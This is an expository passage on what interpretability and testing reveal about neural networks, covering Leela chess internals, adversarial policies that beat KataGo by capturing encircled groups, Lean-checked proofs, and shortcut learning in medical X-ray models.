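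This is a correlation, so the researchers also intervened. Using ordinary positions, they found the direction in the activations that would most increase a preference, then pushed the activations the opposite way. Reducing the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best. With this steering, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

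The 71.7 per cent figure makes steering look more effective than it is, because the network fails every puzzle in that set and steering could not make any result worse. About three-quarters of the correct moves are also checks, and a similar share are captures, so any push towards attacking play should help. In the general set, steering solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which means there was no earlier solution to recover. The experiment shows that caution contributes to these mistakes, but steering does more than restore lost solutions.

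Training would not have rewarded the mistakes. Leela's policy output learns to match the results of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the correct move. The researchers suggest that the network learned caution from ordinary games, where it usually works, and also applies it to rare positions in which it fails.

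The full network is about 600 rating points stronger than layer 13, so leaving out the last layer would not be a good remedy. In real games the tree search can correct the error, but it takes longer than it would with layer 13's probabilities.

### From a known algorithm to a predicted move

These results weaken the case for predicting a network's behavior from an algorithm found inside it. Suppose a researcher finds look-ahead at work in a position, sees that the winning move ranks first at layer 12 and predicts that Leela will play it. In a forgotten puzzle, both observations would be correct, but Leela would play a different move. A researcher who saw only that mistake might wrongly conclude that the network could not find the winning move.

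Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so their data could not include a case where look-ahead found the correct move but the network chose a different one. They did not claim that look-ahead always determines the move.

Knowing about the preference for safety is of limited help in predicting which puzzles the network will forget. In the general puzzle set, 57 per cent of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of solved ones. But the steering results imply that only about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles are forgotten, while the network solves nearly 8,900. So when some layer finds the correct sacrifice, the final output is still right about nine times in ten. To predict the exceptions, researchers would need to know how the last layer balances safety against a winning line, which Sandmann and colleagues say they cannot yet describe precisely. They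 found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested the causes in only one.

### Splitting the network into features

The experiments so far test particular squares, connections or concepts that researchers chose in advance. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to break down the whole computation of a larger Leela network called BT4. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many pieces of information share the same neurons. The researchers therefore trained substitutes that imitate each part of the network using a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once.

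For the feed-forward part of a layer, the substitute computes

z = Top-30(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂z + b₂

where x is the list of activations entering the feed-forward part at one square. Multiplying by W₁ gives 16,384 feature values, and Top-30 keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line combines those 30 into ŷ, an approximation of the real output. Training adjusts the weights to make the approximation close. A similar substitute for attention also records which squares a feature draws on. With both kinds in all 15 layers, there are nearly 500,000 features.

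Three chess players, one rated only a little above 1,000, looked at positions where a feature was active and scored from 1 to 5 how consistent the pattern was. Feed-forward features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and raw neurons 2.05. The features were mostly simple, with average complexity scores of 2.25 and 2.54.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a rule for each of 21 features and used precision and recall to measure how well it matched the feature's activity. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of cases fitting the rule that activate the feature.

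| What the rule describes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| The square where the predicted move lands | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Squares that an opposing rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

When the rook feature is active, its label is almost certainly right, but the feature misses about three-quarters of the squares the rule covers. Someone who used its inactivity to find squares that no rook defends would therefore be wrong much of the time. Lin and colleagues think the network often divides a human idea among several narrower features.

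### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues trace a decision by removing one feature at a time and recording the effect on a move's probability and on later features. They then link the most influential features into what they call a reasoning pathway. In their main example, White's queen, protected by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, while giving 35.8 per cent to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 per cent to a queen capture on d7. BT4 rarely makes this kind of mistake, solving 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

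Some of the pathway makes sense to a chess player. Three attention features carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from d3. Cutting these connections lowered the probability of checkmate from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent, and pushing hard against the features lowered it to 0.7 per cent. Another feature marks squares that Black's rook defends. When the researchers copied its activity onto h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3 per cent.

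Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raised the mating move to 91.7 per cent. Leaving the pawn on the board but removing the feature that detects it raised the move to 90.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute the lapse to the network overvaluing defensive relationships involving this pawn, which makes it less responsive to an immediate win.

Removing the detector confirms that the network relies on it to register the pawn, but does not show why the pawn matters so much. Tests of the later steps had small effects. Pushing against a feature for queen exchanges, which the pawn's detector helps to activate, raised the probability of the mating move by 3.6 percentage points. Copying a threat feature from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by about 3 points. Together, these effects leave most of the 62-point change unexplained, even though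 the position has an obvious answer.

### How much of the computation people can explain

Lin and colleagues' substitutes capture more than 60 per cent of the variation in the output of every part they replace, but are less accurate for attention in the middle layers. The variation they miss may include small details or something decisive in a particular position. The 21 rules also cover only a tiny fraction of the features, and the researchers could not interpret some of the other features.

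The pathways suggest that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. When the 100 most influential features for each of its top two moves are combined, an average of 7 per cent belong to both sets, and under 2 per cent do when the network rates one move much higher. The small overlap fits Cruz's finding that L12H12 mostly handled two lines separately.

Researchers can name tactical features best, because a program can check a label such as "the rook defends this square" on thousands of positions. Positional judgement, which means deciding how much a safer king or a more active bishop is worth, can't be checked by such a rule. Lin and colleagues found one feature that is active across the board when the network rates a position highly. That label is accurate about 90 per cent of the time, but it doesn't explain why the network rates the position highly.

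Their hardest example comes closer to positional judgement. Only a knight sacrifice on e5 keeps White's advantage, and BT4 gives it the highest probability, 42.7 per cent. The pathway includes features for opening a line for a rook, preparing a queen attack on f7 and developing a bishop. A strong player might give the same reasons, although the pathway does not explicitly include the coordination of White's knights. But a player could list all these benefits and still reject the sacrifice, and the labels don't show why the benefits outweigh a knight in this position. Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles also show that the network's weighing can go wrong in the last layer.

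## The weakness in KataGo that its win record did not show

People can count how often a network wins without knowing how it evaluates a position, but a good record doesn't make that understanding unnecessary, because it can hide a serious weakness. KataGo, a Go program that its developer David Wu published in 2019, learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, and professionals and hobbyists practise against it and analyse their games with it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes training a program that plays like a beginner but beat KataGo in nearly every game.

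### KataGo's strength

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an opposing group by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo has never played an official match against the world's best players, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly. The earlier program ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and KataGo was soon beating ELF OpenGo. On a rating scale where the best human had 3,845 points, they estimated KataGo's network at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and at about 4,500 with 512 simulations per move.

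The estimate assumes that if a program beats a strong player, it will also beat anyone that player beats, but the researchers' own experiment contradicted this.

### Training an opponent

Wang and colleagues didn't need to know how KataGo worked internally. They only had to give positions to its network and read the outputs, which anyone who downloads KataGo can do. Their own program started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so training began against early, weak versions. Whenever their program won often enough, the researchers moved to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search.

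The first opponent exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass while behind on points. People normally agree to remove the opponent's hopeless stones before counting, so KataGo would probably have won under that convention. But the researchers used the rules KataGo had trained under. When they added a rule that blocked these early passes, the opponent lost all 1,000 test games.

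The researchers trained a second opponent against the modified KataGo. This training took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own and exposed a weakness that does not depend on scoring rules. The table gives the second opponent's results against KataGo without the added rule.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
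| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. The researchers gave KataGo a billion simulations on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

The program that beats KataGo is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 public games on the Go server KGS. KataGo itself beats professionals, who would easily beat a novice.

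### The encircled group

The opponent starts by placing a few stones where they appear unable to survive. KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the opponent surrounds the ring from the outside, and the ring starts to run out of empty points. KataGo could save it by capturing the stones inside it, which cannot escape, but instead plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. The ring is usually large enough that losing it decides the game.

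In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. The opponent began the inner group at move 20 and began to encircle KataGo's ring of stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In a typical loss, its estimate stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture, so it gives almost no warning.

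People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author whom the paper describes as a Go expert, learned it from the game records and played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs.

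### Looking for the cause

To find out where the network goes wrong, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The change completed or broke a ring but hardly affected the score or the best moves. KataGo's network evaluated the two positions in each pair very differently. Its activations differed most clearly at layer 26, in two or three of the layer's 256 channels (a channel holds one activation for each point on the board). Training on ring positions changed the same channels.

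This shows where the ring has a visible effect, but the researchers acknowledge that the error may begin in an earlier layer. They suggest intervening on the channels. Activation patching, as in the experiments on Leela, would be a stronger test of whether these channels cause the mistake.

Wu suspected that the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network. The network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. It might therefore have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a transformer, which can pass information between distant points in a single layer. The program reached about the level of the best human players with 32,768 simulations per move. An opponent trained against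 it still won 78 per cent of games when the transformer program used twice that many, again by capturing rings. Even the original opponent, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 simulations.

The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional design, although a much deeper transformer might avoid it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable.

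The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that trains only against itself always faces an opponent with the same misjudgement. If neither side attacks ring-shaped groups of stones, no game result corrects the program's evaluation of them. This explanation fits the evidence, but the researchers reached it by elimination and have not tested it directly.

### Attempts at repair

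Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022. He picked ring positions by hand and started 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from them, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new version using only 32 simulations per move. After the opponent was trained further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same version using 4,096 simulations per move.

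Tseng and colleagues then tested a later version of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated attack and repair for nine rounds, and in each repair KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker. The second defence was the transformer. They trained a new opponent against each of the three finished programs.

| Defence | Simulations per move | New opponent's wins |
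|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 4,096 | 59% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these opponents won by capturing rings. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but a person would barely notice these differences, and they do not make the attack harder to stop. After nine rounds, KataGo won most games against every earlier attacker, but it had not learned a general rule about rings. The repairs also made it weaker, and the original KataGo won 66 per cent of games against the repaired version.

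Another opponent found a weakness that did not involve a ring of stones. It led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones that KataGo could not profitably win back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This worked in 91 per cent of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but less often when it searched more.

The repairs did make attacks require more computation, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much wider variety of attacks might eventually succeed. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so later versions may be more resistant. The failure is remarkable because people understood the problem so well. A person could explain the defence to a beginner in a minute, but the developers could not give the network that explanation and had to rely on examples.

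### What a clean record allows one to say

Suppose a program fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common upper limit for p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

ELF OpenGo's record of 20 wins in 20 games is compatible with losing up to 13.9 per cent of games against such players. After 1,000 games without a loss, the limit would be 0.3 per cent.

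The limit applies only to trials drawn in the same way as the ones in the record. Let r be the share of games in which an opponent encircles a ring. Then

loss rate = r × (loss rate with a ring) + (1 − r) × (loss rate without one)

As an invented example, suppose a ring forms in one ordinary game in 100,000, and KataGo loses 97 per cent of those games and none of the others. It would then have a 99 per cent chance of playing 1,000 ordinary games without a loss. The upper limit of 0.3 per cent on its loss rate against ordinary opponents would be correct, since the true rate would be about 0.001 per cent. But against an opponent who creates a ring in every game, it would lose 97 per cent of the time. Testers could not have learned this from the clean record, because those games contained no rings. They would need about 300,000 ordinary games for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

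A clinical trial has the same limitation, since its results describe patients like those who took part. Go players had good reason to keep using KataGo, because most of their games contain nothing like the attack. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) still uses KataGo's forecasts of who will control each point to measure the tension in a position. It checks that measure on KataGo's self-play games, which are a reasonable sample of strong play but are unlikely to contain many rings.

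Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called human robustness. A program fails it if an observer could pick a moment when an ordinary competent player, taking over without hindsight, would consistently do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard, since an amateur can stop the ring attack almost every time. Testing for it requires searching for bad cases, as the opposing programs did, and a search that finds none may have missed some.

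### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can cover cases that no one has tried. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for all 40 whole numbers n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The weaker claim that the formula always gives an odd number can be proved. Since n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even, n² + n is even, and adding 41 makes it odd. This proof holds for every whole number n, including numbers too large to write down.

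People can check that proof in their heads, but other proofs can run to hundreds of pages. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step against fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether anyone understands why it works. Lean users can mark a missing step with the word "sorry". In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with proofs in Lean and a 249-page manuscript, and Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs had no such gaps.

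On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have been formalised, meaning that a Lean version exists. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

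It is not yet known whether the proofs of the unformalised results are correct. Techno-Science notes that a manuscript might contain a subtle error or rely on too strong an assumption. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI accepts this possibility and that the level of checking varies. Specialists will have to read these proofs, or someone will have to translate them into Lean.

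Trusting the unformalised proofs because the formalised ones hold up would repeat the mistake about KataGo's record. The two sets may differ in other ways, such as subject. Lean's main library covers algebra well but has large gaps in subjects such as differential geometry, where formalising a result can require much preparatory work. Success in well-covered fields would therefore be weak evidence about the others.

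Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person still has to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean means the same as the claim in the manuscript. Lean also cannot show that a result is new or important, or give mathematicians the understanding they usually want from a proof. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted said that people still need time to understand the work and connect it to existing mathematics, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

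A comparable proof about KataGo's play would have to cover an enormous number of positions, since Go has about 10¹⁷². A proof about a single position can be feasible. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) uses programs that search until they determine whether a group can survive. One of its problems contains two examples of a rare pattern in which a player lets the opponent capture some stones and then captures stones in return. The faster solver searched 46,557 nodes, or roughly that many positions, and found that Black could live. A neural network had rated one position from the problem at 0.99 for White on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper calls this rating inaccurate and suggests that such patterns may have been too rare in the network's training data.

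## What medical models built by transfer learning pick up from their data

Developers of medical models can't generate more patients whenever they need data, as KataGo's developers could with ring positions. Specialists' labels are also expensive, so medical developers often use transfer learning. The resulting model can pick up misleading cues during both pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Replacing the output layer

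DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a typical model of this kind. They started with DenseNet-121, an image network with about seven million parameters that had already been trained to sort ImageNet's roughly one million photographs into 1,000 classes. For each photograph, the network's second-to-last layer produces 1,024 activations, and the output layer combines them into a score for each class.

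The original output layer scored categories of photograph, such as speedboats, so the researchers replaced it with one that has 15 outputs, for COVID-19 and 14 other findings. Each output is a probability computed from a weighted sum of the 1,024 activations and a constant. The new layer has 15 × 1,024 weights and 15 constants, or 15,375 untrained parameters. More than 99 per cent of the network's parameters therefore start with values learned from photographs. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the network's parameters on labelled X-rays. Developers can also freeze the old layers and train only the new one, which needs less computing but leaves the network's features unchanged.

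Pretraining can also use medical images. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) describes a pneumonia model pretrained on 224,316 chest X-rays of adults and fine-tuned on 4,172 of children. The adult X-rays had labels, but pretraining doesn't require them. Developers can hide part of each scan and train the network to fill it in, using the hidden part as the correct answer. The network may then learn whatever helps it fill the gaps, including normal anatomy and the style of lettering a hospital prints in the corner.

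### What photographs contributed

By 2019 most developers of medical image models pretrained them on everyday photographs, but few had measured the effect. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (*Transfusion*, 2019) trained the same network designs starting from either ImageNet weights or random weights. They trained on about 250,000 retinal photographs, to detect eye damage from diabetes, and on 223,000 chest X-rays. They also designed much smaller networks for comparison. The table gives AUCs for the retinal task.

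| Network | Parameters | Training images | Random start | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 23.6 million | 250,000 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Smallest network | 1.1 million | 250,000 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| Medium-sized network | 8.5 million | 5,000 | 0.936 | 0.939 |

With plenty of data, pretraining hardly changed accuracy. With 5,000 images, pretraining helped the large network, but a smaller one did nearly as well without it. On chest X-rays, pretraining made ResNet-50 slightly better at detecting fluid in the lungs (0.883 to 0.889) and slightly worse at detecting consolidation, in which lung tissue fills up and turns solid (0.855 to 0.844).

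Pretrained networks did learn faster, partly because of the scale of their weights. The researchers replaced each layer's pretrained weights with random ones that had the same average and spread. The new weights contained none of the learned features, but networks that started from them still trained considerably faster. With 10,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 scored 0.933 from an ordinary random start, 0.944 from the rescaled random weights and 0.948 from the pretrained weights, so about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on features learned from photographs.

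Raghu and colleagues compared each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning to find out which features remained. They found meaningful reuse only in the lowest two layers or groups of layers. These contain Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles. Filters generated from a formula worked just as well in the first layer. The lowest layers of large networks also changed little when training started from random weights, so similarity to the starting point doesn't prove that the pretrained features are useful.

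Someone overseeing these models had little reason to ask which photographs they were pretrained on. However, the researchers tested the models on images from the same collections they used for fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether pretraining helps or harms a model at another hospital. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) reports that later studies found pretraining on ImageNet gave good results on colour medical images, but less consistent ones on grey-scale images such as X-rays.

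### Foundation models trained on medical data

Recent medical foundation models learn much more before fine-tuning, and from data closer to the final task. Pleiades, a series of models from the company Prima Mente, learned from human DNA and methylation, small chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, a 2025 preprint, reports 1.9 trillion tokens of training data. Each token represents one letter of the DNA sequence or one methyl tag, and the models learned largely by predicting the next token.

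*Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that the version of Pleiades with 7 billion parameters beat those with 90 million and 600 million on every DNA annotation task tested. In the 2019 study, by contrast, a network with a million parameters nearly matched one with 24 million. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the later result suggests that the largest Pleiades model's extra parameters store knowledge about DNA.

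Other models combine several kinds of record. MIT's Picower Institute announced FINGERS-7B in 2026, a model for predicting Alzheimer's disease from lifestyle, clinical, genetic and protein data on tens of thousands of people at risk. When a model is pretrained on patient data, the data's peculiarities can matter as much as its useful content, as chest X-rays show.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

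In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested each model on X-rays of new patients from those two institutions and on X-rays from Indiana, which they had not used to train any pneumonia model.

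| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on X-rays from both institutions scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, far better than on either institution's patients alone. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH, so a model could score higher on the pooled set by identifying which institution each X-ray came from, without detecting pneumonia any better.

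In a smaller invented example, hospitals A and B each supply X-rays of 100 patients. Forty of A's patients and ten of B's have pneumonia. A model that uses only the overall rate would give everyone a probability of 0.25, for an average squared error of 0.1875. If it also learns to recognise the hospital, it can give A's patients 0.40 and B's patients 0.10, which lowers the error to 0.165 without using any information about their lungs. Gradient descent will therefore tend to strengthen any feature that identifies the hospital.

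The AUC improves too. There are 50 patients with pneumonia and 150 without, which makes 7,500 pairs:

- In 3,600 pairs (40 × 90), the ill patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 600 pairs (10 × 60), the ill patient is from B and the healthy one from A, so it ranks them wrongly.
- In the other 3,300, both are from the same hospital. They tie, and each tie counts as half.

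The AUC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70. In general, if u is the share of ill patients who come from A and v is the share of healthy patients who do,

AUC from the hospital alone = 0.5 + (u − v) / 2

Here u is 0.8 and v is 0.4. If the disease rates were equal, u would equal v and recognising the hospital would not help.

Suppose the model can also detect pneumonia from the lungs well enough to reach an AUC of 0.75 within each hospital, and ranks all of A's patients above all of B's. It ranks 2,475 of the 3,300 same-hospital pairs correctly, along with 3,600 cross-hospital pairs, so its pooled AUC is (3,600 + 2,475) / 7,500 = 0.81. A developer who reported only the pooled figure would overstate the model's ability to detect pneumonia. At a third hospital, all the patients would come from the same place, so the model could reach at most 0.75 if it detected pneumonia from the lungs as well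 as it did at A and B.

Zech and colleagues confirmed that this shortcut was available in the real X-rays. Ranking patients only by their institution's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the source correctly identified 99.95 per cent of NIH X-rays and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai's. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But the token was not necessary, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty.

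They also varied the disease rates directly, drawing 10,000 patients from each institution and keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent. When both institutions had that rate, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the model scored 0.899 on the pooled set but only 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in rates inflated the pooled score, because the researchers changed little else.

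The harm to performance at other hospitals is harder to measure, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. With the original disease rates, the model trained on both institutions had the highest score in Indiana, 0.815, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A shortcut can make a model look far better at the hospitals that supplied its training data without making it worse than the alternatives at other hospitals.

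Training and using a model in a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1 per cent) than emergency patients (32.8 per cent). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one department stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

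Developers can try to train a model not to use a particular cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the X-ray beam's direction through the patient, which often depends on whether the patient is well enough to stand. Training penalised the model when its results revealed the direction, and the model then did better on outside data than a standard one. Developers must identify the cue before they can use this method.

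### COVID-19 models and a perfect shortcut

Early in the pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their normal X-rays from another. This makes u 1 and v 0 in the formula above, so a model can get a perfect AUC of 1.0 by recognising the source. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design with 408 COVID-19 images, collected mainly from figures in scientific articles, and 112,120 images from NIH. The models did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

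The researchers also did the reverse and trained models on the Spanish X-rays. The positive and negative images came from the same region, but the negatives came from one hospital, the positives came from several, and the two sets dated from different periods. These models also failed on outside data, as did simpler networks. Models still failed when tested only on images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which makes it unlikely that the outside patients were merely harder to diagnose.

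To find the cues, the researchers trained a second kind of network to alter X-rays so that negative ones resembled positive ones and vice versa. The network made the lungs more or less cloudy, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed the letters marking left and right and changed the edges of the image. When the researchers swapped these letters by hand between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's estimate changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the model was using the letters.

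Some shortcuts work in every hospital, so a model that uses them can pass external validation. If more men than women in a collection have COVID-19, a model can improve its predictions by recognising sex, and DeGrave and colleagues found that networks recognise sex from X-rays well on outside data too. Treatment can create the same problem. Zech and colleagues note that many X-rays labelled with a collapsed lung show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that had learned to detect tubes could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

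Later researchers developed ways to check data before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of cue. These networks detected telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three includes the Spanish COVID-19 images that DeGrave and colleagues used, so a collection can pass these checks and still provide other shortcuts when developers combine it with a second source.

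Better data does not guarantee stable results. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, 2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. Ueda, Walston and colleagues (*Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare*, 2025) still say that models trained at one hospital often perform worse at another.

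### Models that recognise a patient's race

Researchers could eventually see the metal token and the letters, but they have had much more trouble with the signal examined in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays from three large collections, the AUC for Black patients was about 0.98 or higher when a network was tested on the collection it was trained on, and at least 0.95 on the others. For chest CT scans, with only Black and White as options, the AUC was 0.96 on the training collection and 0.87 and 0.90 on other collections. For mammograms it was 0.81.

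Radiologists generally believe that they cannot do this, and the researchers, several of whom are radiologists, agree. The main paper doesn't report testing radiologists on the task, so the size of the gap between people and machines is unknown. Earlier networks had already predicted patients' sex from retinal photographs, which specialists had also not thought possible.

Gichoya and colleagues tested a series of explanations:

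| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from both | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | Predict race from all four | 0.65 at most |
| Denser bones | Limit the brightest pixels in the X-ray | 0.94 or higher |

The values in the first four rows are too low to explain the networks' success, and the last row shows that the networks barely needed the brightest areas, though the researchers concede that some bone may have remained visible. Recognition also worked in X-rays with no disease, and when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. But a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which the main paper does not explain. Balancing the data may have left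 fewer images for training, but disease could also play some part.

The researchers then degraded the images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 × 160 pixels or more, and was better than chance even at 4 × 4. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Networks trained on images filtered to keep only fine detail still performed well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. One-ninth of an image was usually almost as good as the whole, and the AUC was still at least 0.67 when the researchers covered the areas that heat maps highlighted.

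So the signal is spread across the image and across coarse and fine detail, and the researchers could not say what it is. They contrast their result with an earlier one by Jabbour and colleagues, who reached only 0.66 on 1,296 X-rays. Jabbour's team had pretrained on two large public collections and fine-tuned only the final layers, which Gichoya and colleagues suggest may have hurt performance. If so, a failure to find a signal in a transfer-learned model could reflect how the model was trained.

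A network that can recognise race when trained to do so may not use race when it diagnoses disease. The formula for hospitals shows that using race would help it predict the labels whenever they are more common in one group than another. Other studies had found that chest X-ray models wrongly classified more Black and female patients as healthy. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that models "appear to make use of this capability", but this goes further than their experiments, which did not test whether recognising race caused those errors. Their recommendation to compare a model's errors across racial groups does not depend on that conclusion. They make it because removing the signal of race from images may be impossible.

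### Looking inside a model for Alzheimer's disease

The X-ray researchers mostly changed the input and watched the output. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying neural networks, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* with Prima Mente in January 2026. The paper describes an attempt to find an unknown signal by examining activations in the largest version of the Pleiades model.

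Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente's team used Pleiades to process these fragments from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. The patients and the healthy participants were similar in age and sex. A second network combined Pleiades' activations for each region of DNA, then combined the regions into one prediction per person.

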